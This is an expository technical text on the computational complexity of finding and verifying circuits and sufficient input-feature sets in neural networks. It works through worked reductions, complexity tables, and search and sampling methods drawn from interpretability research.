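Subset-sum is hard only when the integers have many digits. If the weights are small integers, an algorithm can solve it quickly by listing every reachable sum. However, a similar problem is to decide whether an output stays the same no matter which set of at most k neurons from a given group is ablated. Adolfi and colleagues showed that this problem is intractable even when k, the depth and the largest weight are all small.

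Even sufficiency is hard to check if the circuit must match the network on every binary input. Take a network that evaluates a logical formula and passes the result through one last hidden neuron to the output. Let the circuit be everything except that neuron, which is set to zero. The circuit always outputs 0, so it matches the network on every input exactly when the formula is never true. Checking this is coNP-complete, even though the circuit leaves out only one neuron.

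Once a circuit is known to be sufficient on every input, a prover can show that it is locally minimal by naming, for each component, one input on which the circuit fails without that component. The verifier checks each of these inputs with two forward passes. In the XOR network's circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, the input (0, 1) shows that v₁ is needed, and (1, 0) shows that v₂ and v₃ are. It is therefore much easier to prove that a component is needed than to prove that the circuit is sufficient on every input.

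To prove that a circuit is subset-minimal over all inputs, the prover must show that each proper subset of it fails on some input, although one input may work for many subsets. To prove that the circuit is the smallest, the prover must rule out every smaller circuit in the network, including those that share no components with it. This means proving a "no" answer to the Σ2p-complete search problem that Adolfi and colleagues studied, and a certificate for that answer could be very large.

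Whether a set is minimal also depends on the inputs considered. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies which input variables, rather than which internal components, a fixed system can do without. Its example is a digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks are enough to recover every prediction, but on all 4¹⁶ possible images (about 4.3 billion), the smallest sufficient set has 15 blocks. The classifier is a decision tree, which divides the images into boxes that each receive one prediction, so Simas could compare the boxes instead of running the classifier on every image. For systems described by Boolean circuits, Simas proved that checking whether at least one input variable can be dropped is coNP-complete.

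### A minimal circuit that contains a smaller one

Researchers who study language models often use criteria from Kevin Wang and colleagues, who published the GPT-2 circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences. Let F(C) be the average score of circuit C on the task, let M be the full model, and let C∖K be the circuit C without the components in K. The criteria are

- *faithfulness*: |F(C) − F(M)| is small
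- *completeness*: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C
- *minimality*: for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C such that |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

In a forum post on these criteria, Niels and Iván give an example of a circuit that is faithful, complete and minimal even though it contains a smaller circuit that also meets all three criteria. Their model adds the outputs of a node A that does the task perfectly, a node that always outputs −1 and a node that always outputs +1. The two constants cancel, so ablating only one of them makes the sum wrong and lowers the score from 1 to 0. The larger circuit is the full model {A, −1, +1}, and the smaller one is {A}.

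Like {v₁, v₂, v₃} in the XOR network, the full model is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, because the minimality criterion tests one component at a time. Niels and Iván suggest that the score should cover every subset instead, which would again require exponentially many tests.

They also point out that {A, +1} is incomplete and becomes complete when +1 is removed. This is odd for a property meant to detect missing parts. It happens because completeness with K empty is faithfulness, so any superfluous node that hurts the score also makes the circuit incomplete.

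The set K in the minimality criterion allows for backup components. In a second example from the post, A does half of a task, and B₁ does the other half while suppressing B₂, which takes over if B₁ is ablated. The circuit {A, B₁, B₂} is not locally minimal, since removing either B₁ or B₂ alone doesn't lower the score. It still meets the minimality criterion, because once B₂ is removed, removing B₁ lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. It is also the only one of the three faithful circuits that is complete. Niels and Iván say there are arguments for and against requiring all the backups. A circuit without them is a shorter description of how the model normally works, but it leads to wrong predictions about what happens when B₁ is ablated.

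The minimality criterion is easy to check if the prover supplies a suitable K for each component, since the verifier then needs at most two scores per component. Completeness must hold for every K, so the prover cannot shorten the check by supplying particular sets. Wang and colleagues tested sets chosen at random, by the role of the attention heads, or with a greedy search for the largest discrepancy. These tests can refute completeness but not prove it.

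Whether a circuit meets these criteria can also depend on how finely the researcher divides the network, even though the division does not change the computation. The full model is minimal if the two constant nodes count as separate components, but not if they count as one, because removing both together changes nothing. Subset-minimality avoids this problem because the pieces of a removable component can still be removed together after a split.

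### When removing one component at a time is enough

In some of these examples, adding components to a faithful circuit makes it unfaithful. In the XOR network, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. A test of faithfulness is *monotonic* if adding components to a faithful circuit always gives another faithful circuit.

Under a monotonic test, every locally minimal circuit is subset-minimal. Suppose a circuit C contains a smaller faithful circuit D, and let i be a component of C that is not in D. Removing i from C leaves a circuit that still contains D, so it is faithful by monotonicity, and C is not locally minimal. If every single removal makes C unfaithful, then C is subset-minimal, so k + 2 passes are enough to check subset-minimality on one input.

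If a test only checks whether the score for a label stays above a threshold, and the network has one hidden layer in which no neuron lowers that score, the test is monotonic because adding neurons cannot lower the score. Most tests that compare a circuit's output with the network's are not guaranteed to be monotonic, since adding a component may push the circuit's output away from the network's.

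Hadad and colleagues proved monotonicity for a stricter kind of test that uses two input regions, Z and Z′. The circuit runs on any input in Z, while the components outside it take the activations they would have on any input in Z′. The output must stay within δ of the full network's output for every combination of the two inputs. The proof needs two conditions:

- Z′ contains Z.
- The activations that arise on Z′ are *closed under concatenation*. If some components take their values from one input in Z′ and the others take theirs from another, a single input in Z′ must produce the same combination.

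The argument is easiest to follow with one hidden layer. Suppose that C passes the test, and add a component c. In the larger circuit, c takes its value from the input z in Z, while the components still outside the circuit take theirs from an input z′ in Z′. Since Z′ contains Z, both inputs are in Z′, so by the second condition a single input in Z′ gives c and the outside components these same values. The test of C already covered that input, so C can produce any output that the larger circuit can. Since C passes, the larger circuit does too.

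The second condition is essential. Suppose the network is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, with hidden nodes v₁, v₂ and v₃ in that order, and both regions are the interval from 0 to 1. The circuit {v₃} passes with δ = 0, because v₁ and v₂ always receive the same patched value and cancel. The circuit {v₁, v₃} fails because, on the input 1 with v₂ patched from the input 0, it outputs 2 instead of 1. No single input gives v₁ the value 1 and v₂ the value 0, since their values are always equal in the unpatched network.

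The condition is also very demanding. In a plain feed-forward network where every neuron is a component, it forces every neuron after the first hidden layer to be constant over Z′. This is because the first hidden layer determines everything after it, so its activations on one input can be combined with a later neuron's activation on another only if that neuron has the same value on both inputs. Most networks of interest will not satisfy the condition exactly, so the theorem does not apply to them, although the test may still behave monotonically in practice.

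The test also takes a lot of computation, because each application covers a whole region and so requires a query to a verification tool rather than a forward pass. Monotonicity reduces the number of queries needed to check subset-minimality from exponential to linear in k, but each query can still be hard.

### Proving that no smaller circuit exists

A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest, but under a monotonic test there is sometimes a short proof that it is. The proof uses *blocking sets*. A set of components is a blocking set if every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. Adolfi and colleagues call such a set a *necessary circuit* and proved that finding one of bounded size is NP-hard.

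Under a monotonic test, a verifier can check a proposed blocking set by ablating it in the full network and testing whether the rest is faithful. If the rest is unfaithful, so is every smaller circuit that avoids the set, so the verifier doesn't have to test each one. This check fails without monotonicity. Removing v₁ from the XOR network makes it unfaithful, but {v₁} is not a blocking set, because {v₂, v₄} avoids it and is faithful.

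Under a monotonic test, a circuit is faithful exactly when it shares at least one component with every blocking set. A faithful circuit does so by definition. If a circuit is unfaithful, the components outside it form a blocking set, and the circuit shares none of them. A set that shares an element with every set in a collection is a *hitting set* of that collection, so the smallest faithful circuits are the smallest hitting sets of the blocking sets. Hadad and colleagues proved this, and also that the smallest blocking sets are the smallest hitting sets of the faithful circuits.

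This duality gives a lower bound on the size of a faithful circuit. Suppose the prover presents k blocking sets, no two of which share a component. Every faithful circuit needs at least one component from each set, so it has at least k components. If the supplied circuit is faithful and has exactly k components, no faithful circuit is smaller.

In the example with backups, suppose a circuit counts as faithful if its score is 1. The faithful circuits are then {A, B₁}, {A, B₂} and {A, B₁, B₂}, and the test is monotonic. Ablating A lowers the score to 0.5, as does ablating B₁ and B₂ together, which makes {A} and {B₁, B₂} disjoint blocking sets. A faithful circuit must contain a component from each, so none is smaller than {A, B₁}.

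If a circuit has 10 of a network's 30 components and the test is monotonic and uses one input, the verifier needs 12 passes: one of the full network, one of the circuit and one for each of the 10 blocking sets. Trying every smaller set instead of using the blocking sets would take 22,964,089 passes.

But there may be too few disjoint blocking sets to prove that a circuit is as small as possible. Suppose a network has 10 interchangeable components, and any 6 of them suffice but no fewer do. A blocking set must then contain at least 5 components, so at most two blocking sets can be disjoint. Two disjoint blocking sets prove only that a faithful circuit has at least 2 components, while the true minimum is 6.

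Overlapping blocking sets can give a better bound. Every faithful circuit is a hitting set of any collection of blocking sets, so it is at least as large as the collection's smallest hitting set. In the example, the collection of all sets of 5 components gives the exact answer, 6, but it has 252 members. Finding the size of a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, though existing solvers can often do it in practice. Hadad and colleagues used this method on a small digit classifier, with blocking sets of at most three components, and some of the circuits they found matched the bound.

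## Finding the smallest sufficient circuit

A verifier who receives a circuit can check it on one input with two forward passes. The prover has the harder job of finding the circuit among all the subsets of the network's neurons. Adolfi and colleagues studied how much computation this search takes in the worst case, and whether it becomes manageable when the network is shallow, the circuit is small or an approximate answer is enough.

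### The search problem

Their networks are multi-layer perceptrons with ReLU neurons. The output neuron gives 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A circuit consists of some of the neurons and all the connections among them, which amounts to setting every other neuron to zero. It must include the input and output neurons. The problem for one input is:

Given a network M, an input x and a whole number u, find a circuit C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or report that none exists.

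Without the limit u, the problem would be trivial because the full network would always be a solution. Deciding whether a solution exists is in NP because the circuit serves as the certificate. To show that the problem is also NP-hard, Adolfi and colleagues start from the clique problem: given a graph and a number k, are there k vertices with an edge between every two of them? Such a group of vertices is a *clique* and has k(k − 1)/2 edges.

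### From cliques to circuits

The reduction turns the graph into a network with four layers:

1. One input neuron, which receives the input 1 and passes it on.
2. One neuron for each vertex, which copies the input neuron and so outputs 1.
3. One neuron for each edge, which adds the outputs of its two end vertices and subtracts 1. It outputs 1 only if both vertex neurons are in the circuit.
4. One output neuron, which adds up the edge neurons and subtracts k(k − 1)/2 − 1. Its sum is positive only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons output 1.

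The limit u is k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2, which is enough for the edges and vertices of one k-clique plus the input and output neurons. A graph with fewer than k(k − 1)/2 edges cannot contain the clique, so the reduction can handle it separately. For any other graph, the full network outputs 1.

Take a graph with vertices a, b, c, d and e and edges ab, ac, bc, cd and de, and let k be 3. The network has 12 neurons, and u is 8.

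| Vertex neurons in the circuit | Edge neurons in the circuit | Size of the circuit | Sum at the output neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | ab, ac, bc, cd, de | 12 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 1 |
| a, b, c | ab, ac, bc | 8 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c, d | ab, bc, cd | 9 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| b, c, d | ac, bc, cd | 8 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit built from the triangle a, b, c gives the right output within the limit. In the last row, the neuron for ac outputs 0 because vertex a is missing.

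The same reasoning works for every graph. A circuit that outputs 1 needs at least k(k − 1)/2 active edge neurons, along with the vertex neurons for both ends of each edge. Fewer than k vertices have too few edges among them, so the circuit needs at least k vertex neurons. The size limit allows no more than k, so the circuit has exactly k vertices with k(k − 1)/2 edges among them, which form a clique. Conversely, every clique of size k gives a circuit of the allowed size. A fast algorithm for finding circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly.

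The reduction also proves that the circuit problem is W[1]-hard, not just NP-hard, even when the depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the weights, the biases and the circuit's size are all parameters at once. This follows because the clique problem is W[1]-hard for the parameter k. However large the graph is, the network has four layers, one input, one output and no weight larger than 1, and its biases and the circuit's size depend only on k. Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits is therefore not enough to make it tractable.

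Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is fixed-parameter tractable in the total number of neurons, n, or in depth and width together. But the algorithm tries all 2ⁿ subsets, so it is of little use beyond a few dozen neurons.

### Circuits that work on every input

The global problem is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that matches the network on every binary input. The clique network is enough to prove this NP-hard. It has only two inputs, and every circuit outputs 0 on the input 0, as the full network does, so a circuit only has to match the network on the input 1. With many inputs, the problem rises to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, since it has the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, C(x) = M(x)?"

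To prove that it is Σ2p-complete, Adolfi and colleagues use a problem about tautologies. The formula is a list of terms joined by "or", where each term joins three variables or negated variables with "and". The formula is true under every assignment, and the question is whether some k of its terms are enough to keep it true under every assignment. For example,

(a and b) or (not a) or (not b) or (a and not b)

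is a tautology, and so are its first three terms on their own. No two terms are enough. (Terms shorter than three can repeat a variable.)

The network for such a formula has these neurons:

- an input neuron for each variable
- two neurons for each variable, one for the variable and one for its negation
- a neuron for each term, which outputs 1 when the term is true
- a guard neuron
- a second neuron for each term, which outputs 1 when both the term's first neuron and the guard do
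- an output neuron, which gives 1 if any of these second neurons does.

The guard makes sure that a circuit can save neurons only by dropping terms. On every input, exactly one of the two neurons for each of the n variables outputs 1. The guard adds up the outputs of all 2n neurons and subtracts n − 1, so it outputs 1 when the circuit contains all of them. If one is missing, the guard outputs 0 on some input, and so does the circuit.

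The full network always outputs 1. A circuit that matches it must contain 3n + 2 neurons (the inputs, the variables and their negations, the guard and the output) and two more for each term it keeps. So a matching circuit with at most 3n + 2k + 2 neurons exists exactly when some k terms form a tautology. For the formula above, the network has 16 neurons and the smallest global circuit has 14.

A verifier checking that 14-neuron circuit has to confirm that its three terms form a tautology. Checking for a tautology is coNP-complete for formulas with many variables.

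Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap between local and global problems partly explains *interpretability illusions*, cases where a circuit matches the model on a test set but fails elsewhere. The theorem is consistent with such failures, but they can also occur simply because a test on 100 prompts doesn't cover the prompts where the circuit fails.

### Other questions about circuits

Researchers ask about circuits in other ways too, and Adolfi and colleagues classified several of these questions:

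- *Necessary circuit*: is there a blocking set of at most k neurons? (The input and output neurons do not count, since every circuit contains them.)
- *Ablation*: is there a set of at most k neurons whose ablation changes the network's output?
- *Clamping*: is there a set of at most k neurons that changes the output when all of them are fixed at a given value?
- *Patching*: is there a set of at most k neurons such that overwriting their activations with those from an input y makes the network give y's output on each of several other inputs?
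- *Robustness*: does the output survive the ablation of every set of at most k neurons from a given group H?
- *Counting*: how many sufficient circuits of at most u neurons are there?
- *Concept neurons*: are there at least k neurons whose activation reaches a threshold on every input in one set, such as pictures of dogs, and stays below it on every input in another? Adolfi and colleagues call them "gnostic neurons".

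The table gives their results. "Open" marks problems they left open, and a dash means the column does not apply. The fourth column treats the network's depth and the size of the requested set as parameters.

| Question | One input | Every input | Depth and set size small | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete | W[1]-hard | ruled out |
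| The same, but subset-minimal | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p | W[1]-hard | open |
| Subset-minimal circuit of any size | open | open | open | – |
| Quasi-minimal circuit of any size | in P | open | – | – |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Σ2p | NP-hard, in Σ2p | W[1]-hard | ruled out |
| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p | W[1]-hard | ruled out |
| Clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p | W[1]-hard | ruled out |
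| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p | W[2]-hard | ruled out |
| Quasi-minimal patching | in P | open | – | – |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π2p | coW[1]-hard | open |
| Counting sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard | #W[1]-hard | – |
| Concept neurons | in P | open | – | – |

Π2p contains the problems that ask whether, for every choice, some response works. Questions that are W[2]-hard, coW[1]-hard or #W[1]-hard are also believed not to be fixed-parameter tractable. Adolfi and colleagues say in their text that global ablation and clamping are NP-complete and that global counting is #P-complete, but their proofs support only the weaker entries shown here.

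Concept neurons are easy to find because each neuron can be checked separately. With 100 pictures of dogs and 100 other pictures, 200 forward passes give every activation needed, and the only remaining step is to compare the activations with the threshold. The hard questions in the table are about sets of neurons, where the effect of one neuron depends on which others are present.

For necessary circuits, unusually, even the local question has the form of a second-level problem. A proposed set has to overlap with every sufficient circuit, and a network can have exponentially many of those. Finding the same neuron in a few sufficient circuits therefore doesn't show that the neuron is necessary.

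The local robustness question is manageable if the group H is small. A verifier can ablate every subset of H, which for 10 neurons takes 1,023 ablated passes and one pass of the full network. Adolfi and colleagues write that a small H also makes the global question tractable, but their proof also assumes a small number of inputs, and they list the case without that assumption as open in their table. The global question is in fact coNP-hard even if H contains a single neuron, because checking a circuit that leaves out only one neuron of the formula network from the previous section is already coNP-complete.

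Two entries for subset-minimal circuits can also be made more precise. Any sufficient circuit of at most u neurons contains a subset-minimal one, so the problems in the first two rows of the table have the same answer. The global version in the second row is therefore Σ2p-complete too.

The complexity of finding a subset-minimal circuit of any size is open for networks that output 0 or 1, but the problem is NP-hard if the output is a number that the circuit must match exactly. In the subset-sum networks of the previous section, the full network is subset-minimal exactly when no group of weights sums to zero. An algorithm that always finds a subset-minimal circuit would solve subset-sum, because it would return the full network only when no such group exists.

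The counting result follows from the clique network, where each clique of size k corresponds to exactly one circuit of the allowed size. Adolfi and colleagues wanted to know whether good circuits are common enough for a heuristic search to find one by chance. If a network has many sufficient circuits, finding one may be easier, but each is a competing explanation of the same behaviour.

### Settling for an approximate answer

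A researcher may be happy with a circuit that is slightly larger than the smallest one, or with an algorithm that occasionally fails. Adolfi and colleagues considered five such relaxations:

- a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons
- a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, which gets within any chosen percentage of the smallest size but may take much longer as the percentage shrinks
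- an algorithm that is always fast and gives wrong answers on only a small number of instances
- a randomized algorithm that is always fast and very probably right
- a randomized algorithm that is always right and very probably fast.

They conclude that standard conjectures rule out all five for the entries marked "ruled out" in the table.

A variation on the clique network shows that allowing a fixed number of extra neurons does not make the smallest circuit problem easier. Suppose an algorithm always found a circuit at most five neurons larger than the smallest. In the variation, six copies replace each vertex neuron, and an edge neuron outputs 1 only if all 12 copies of its end vertices are in the circuit. Each additional vertex then adds six neurons, so the algorithm's circuit could not include any unnecessary vertices. The algorithm would therefore find a clique of size k whenever the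 graph contained one.

The proof for patching also shows that the smallest patch is hard to approximate. It uses the *dominating set* problem, which asks for a small set of vertices such that every other vertex is next to one of them. The network has a neuron for each vertex, which is 1 on one input and 0 on another input, y. The network's output changes to its output on y only if every vertex has a 0 at itself or at one of its neighbours. Patching a vertex neuron from y sets it to 0, so the smallest patch has exactly as many neurons as the smallest dominating set. Unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a dominating set within any constant factor of the smallest, so none finds a patch within any constant factor of the smallest either. Similar proofs cover ablation, clamping and necessary circuits.

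The result about the size of sufficient circuits is weaker. It rules out an approximation scheme, but not, for example, an algorithm that finds circuits at most twice as large as the smallest. The proof also requires every neuron in a circuit to receive input from another neuron in it. Without this condition, the proof fails under plain zero ablation, because its network contains neurons that output 1 when they receive no input, and these produce the correct output even with most of the network missing. The size of the smallest circuit then no longer depends on the graph.

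### Using satisfiability solvers

Because the local problem is in NP, a program can translate it into a logical formula for a SAT solver. The formula has one variable for each neuron, which is true if the neuron is in the circuit. Other variables represent the binary digits of the activations. Clauses make those digits follow the network's arithmetic and limit the circuit to u neurons. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when such a circuit exists.

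SAT solvers take exponential time on some formulas, but they often solve very large ones that arise in practice. They have been developed for decades, while the heuristics researchers use to find circuits are newer and less well understood. Adolfi and colleagues see using these solvers as the practical benefit of membership in NP, although they did not test this approach on a network.

The solver can find the smallest circuit in a network of 1,000 neurons with about 10 runs at different values of u. In the last step, it must show that no smaller circuit exists. Many solvers can write out a proof of this for another program to check, but the proof can be exponentially long.

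The size of the formula also limits this method. With 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic takes very roughly a thousand clauses per weight, so a network with 10,000 weights needs about 10 million clauses, and one with a billion weights about a trillion.

Solvers are less help with the global problem, because it has no polynomial-time translation into a single SAT formula unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. One alternative is to use two solvers in turn. The first finds a circuit that is correct on a short list of inputs, and the second looks for an input on which that circuit fails. Any such input goes on the list, and the process repeats until the second solver finds none. This method always ends with a correct answer, but it may need exponentially many rounds.

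### Searching for a quasi-minimal circuit

To get a tractable problem, Adolfi and colleagues dropped the limit on size and asked only for a quasi-minimal circuit, together with one component whose removal breaks it. A binary search finds one quickly. It puts the neurons in some order and removes them one at a time, which gives a chain of nested circuits from the full network down to the empty one. The full network passes the test, and the search assumes that the empty circuit fails. (If it passes, it is already the smallest circuit.)

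The search tests the circuit in the middle of the chain. If it passes, the search continues between that circuit and the empty one, and otherwise between the full network and that circuit. Each test halves the remaining stretch, in which the largest circuit always passes and the smallest always fails. When only two neighbouring circuits remain, the search returns the one that passes, with the single neuron they differ by as the critical component. This takes about log₂ n tests for n neurons, or about 10 for a network of 1,000.

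The subset-sum network from the previous section shows that the guarantee is weak. Suppose the search removes the network's five hidden neurons, with weights 4, −6, 2, 9 and 5, in that order.

| Weights removed | Output | Equal to 14? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | yes |
| 4 | 10 | no |
| 4, −6 | 16 | no |
| 4, −6, 2 | 14 | yes |
| 4, −6, 2, 9 | 5 | no |
| all | 0 | no |

The chain has no exact middle, so the search can begin with either the third or the fourth row. If it begins with the third, it returns the full network, with the neuron of weight 4 as the critical component. If it begins with the fourth, it returns the smaller circuit {9, 5}. Both answers are quasi-minimal. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order with a heuristic, for example one based on gradients, so the search tends to find smaller circuits.

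The same idea works for patching. The chain begins with no neurons patched and ends with all of them patched, which always gives y's output. For global circuits, the search still needs only about 10 tests for 1,000 neurons, but each test is a coNP-complete problem about all inputs.

Hadad and colleagues compare the binary search with two slower searches. A *greedy* search goes through the components once and removes each one if the circuit still passes without it. An *exhaustive* search repeats this pass until no component can be removed.

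| Search | Tests for n components | Tests for n = 1,000 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | about log₂ n | 10 | returns a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Greedy | n | 1,000 | passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Exhaustive | at most n(n + 1)/2 | 500,500 | returns a locally minimal circuit |

The greedy search passes through a quasi-minimal circuit but may not return one, because a component that was critical when the search tested it may stop being critical later. Suppose three neurons contribute 3, 3 and −2 to an output of 4, and a circuit passes if its output is within 2 of that. Removing either 3 changes the output to 1, so the greedy search keeps both. It then removes −2, since an output of 6 is close enough. In the remaining circuit {3, 3}, neither neuron is critical, because removing one gives an output of 3, which also passes. The search therefore returns a circuit that is not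 quasi-minimal, although the full network was. The exhaustive search goes through the neurons again and ends with one neuron that contributes 3.

The number of tests matters most when each test is slow. If each test is a one-minute query to a verification tool, then for 1,000 components the binary search takes 10 minutes, the greedy search 17 hours and the exhaustive search up to 348 days.

A monotonic test improves these guarantees. If removing a component breaks a circuit, removing it also breaks every smaller circuit that contains it, so a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. Repeated binary searches can do the same with fewer tests. Each search finds one component that the circuit must keep, and later searches leave that component in. For a circuit of 10 components in a network of 1,000, this takes about 100 tests. Finding the smallest circuit is still NP-hard, even with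 a monotonic test.

Adolfi and colleagues use quasi-minimality to explain the mixed results of existing tools. The algorithm that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 goes through a model's components one at a time and removes each one if doing so changes the model's behaviour little enough. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this is why its circuits often contain superfluous parts and why its performance varies between tasks. The example with 3, 3 and −2 shows how a search of this kind can leave a superfluous part behind, but it doesn't establish that this caused the published discrepancies, which differences in ablation methods could also produce.

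### Which networks the theorems cover

In 2019 Venkatakrishnan Ramaswamy had already analyzed a small set of similar circuit problems for models of biological nervous systems, using a notion close to quasi-minimality. Those models are general graphs, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that results about them do not carry over to artificial networks. One important difference is that general graphs can contain loops, while a multi-layer perceptron has none and finishes after a single pass. Questions about networks with loops can be PSPACE-hard, because a network of n on-off neurons can go through as many as 2ⁿ states before it repeats one.

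The theorems of Adolfi and colleagues apply to multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) with single neurons as components. Transformers contain MLPs, so the results are relevant to searches for individual neurons in language models. They do not directly cover circuits made of attention heads, whole MLP layers or connections, which are the components researchers use to describe most circuits in language models. A model has far fewer heads than neurons, but even the smallest version of GPT-2 has 144, and trying every subset would take about 2 × 10⁴³ tests.

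Most of the results also assume zero ablation. The versions that use clamping or patching, which substitute other values, are also hard, but no theorem in the table covers mean ablation. In most of the proofs, the output is 0 or 1 and the circuit must match it exactly. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether the search becomes easier if the output isn't limited to 0 or 1 and the circuit only has to approximate it.

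## Sufficient sets of input features, exact and with tolerance

An explanation can name input features instead of internal components. A set of features is *sufficient* for a decision if the network gives the same output whenever those features keep their values, whatever values the others take. For example, an applicant's income and existing debt are sufficient for a loan rejection if no change to the rest of the application would have led to approval.

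*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that reads eight bits and outputs 1 if three zeros occur in a row. On the input 01000010 it outputs 1. Bits 3, 4 and 5 form a sufficient set, and so do bits 4, 5 and 6. No two bits are sufficient, because the other six could all be 1.

The claim that a set of features is sufficient is local, since it explains one decision, but it covers every setting of the free features. A verifier therefore can't check it with two forward passes, the way it can check a circuit on one input. If a set fixes 5 of 20 binary features, it has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 *completions*, the inputs that share those 5 values.

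### Linear models, decision diagrams and networks

How hard such sets are to check and find depends on the kind of model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three kinds, all with binary inputs and a yes-or-no output:

- A *perceptron* computes one weighted sum and outputs 1 if it is at least zero.
- A *free binary decision diagram* asks about one feature at a time, lets each answer determine the next question, and never asks about the same feature twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case.
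- A *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP) is the plain ReLU network of the earlier sections.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | in P | in P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | in P | Σ2p-complete |
| How many completions give output 1? | in P | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Can changing at most k features flip the decision? | in P | in P | NP-complete |

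To check whether a set of features is sufficient in a decision diagram, the verifier follows every branch that agrees with the fixed features and looks for a leaf with the other label, visiting each node at most once. Finding the smallest sufficient set, however, is NP-complete even for decision trees.

For a perceptron, both tasks are easy. Suppose it outputs 1 when 5a + 3b − 2c + d − 4 ≥ 0, and the input is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 1, which gives a sum of 5. Flipping a, b, c or d lowers the sum by 5, 3, 2 or 1 respectively, 11 in total. If the fixed features account for at least 6 of the 11, the others can lower the sum by at most 5, so the output stays 1. Feature a alone accounts for only 5, but a and b together account for 8. The best k features to fix are always the k whose flips lower the sum most, so sorting solves the problem.

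For an MLP, checking that a set is sufficient is a verification problem over all the free features, and finding the smallest such set adds a search. These hardness results hold even for networks with only a few layers, so Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity to separate shallow networks from deep ones on the last question in the table. They proved that the question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, under a standard conjecture and with limits on the precision of the weights. They present complexity as a formal proxy for interpretability and do not claim that it captures what people find understandable.

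In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) extended the result for MLPs beyond binary inputs, to ReLU networks with any discrete or continuous inputs, where the features outside the set may vary within a region around the input. If those features take one fixed baseline value, as in zero ablation, finding the smallest set is NP-complete, and checking a proposed set takes one extra forward pass. The researchers also trained networks to output a small set along with each prediction. Training encourages these sets to be sufficient but doesn't guarantee it, so they still have to be verified.

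### Allowing some error

Exact sufficient sets are often too large to explain much. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that an attacker can change an image classifier's label by altering a small patch, so a sufficient set has to cover most of the image, whatever the object in it. They therefore ask only that the decision survives with probability at least δ when random values replace the free features:

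P( f(y) = f(x) | y agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ.

Here x is the input, S is the set, and y is a uniformly random binary input. Such a set is *δ-sufficient*. In the example with three zeros, fixing bits 3 and 4 keeps the output at 1 with probability 25/32, or about 0.78, so these two bits are enough at δ = 0.75.

Allowing a tolerance makes the sets smaller but makes the problem of finding them harder to solve exactly. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, proved that deciding whether a δ-sufficient set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for ½ ≤ δ < 1. The 2021 version covers every δ strictly between 0 and 1. NP^PP is like NP, except that the verifier can also solve any PP problem in one step. The NP part is choosing a set, and the PP part is checking it, which amounts to counting completions. By Toda's theorem,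 NP^PP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, including the Σ2p problem of finding an exact set.

The hardness proof starts from a problem about formulas: can someone set the first k variables so that more than half of the settings of the rest make the formula true? A prover who looks for a sufficient set cannot choose values, only which features keep the values they have. The reduction therefore gives each of the k variables a twin. In the input to be explained, the variable is 0 and its twin is 1, so fixing the variable amounts to choosing 0 and fixing the twin amounts to choosing 1. Whenever a variable and its twin differ, an extra random bit decides whether to flip the result, which turns the output into a fair coin toss. Only the completions in which all twins agree, a share of 1/2ᵏ, can move the probability away from ½. If the chosen values make the formula true with probability p,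 the output is 1 with probability

½ + (p − ½)/2ᵏ.

With k = 10 and p = 0.6, this is about 0.5001. The verifier has to distinguish such a number from exactly ½, and the difference halves with each additional variable.

### Sampling settles the check

Few users of an explanation care about a difference of 0.0001 in the probability that a set of features keeps the decision. Suppose the verifier must accept sets for which this probability is at least δ, must reject those for which it is at most δ − γ, and may answer either way in between. It can then draw n random completions, run the network on each, and accept if the share with an unchanged decision is at least δ − γ/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample average is far from the true one, the verifier answers wrongly with probability at most e^(−nγ²/2).

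Telling a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.85 corresponds to γ = 0.1. To keep the chance of error to at most 1%, the verifier needs e^(−n/200) ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ 200 · ln 100, or about 920 samples. It accepts if at least 90% of them keep the decision. The number of samples is the same for 40 free features, which have about 10¹² completions, as for 4,000. Testing 1,000 candidate sets with at most a 1% chance of any error takes about 2,300 samples per candidate.

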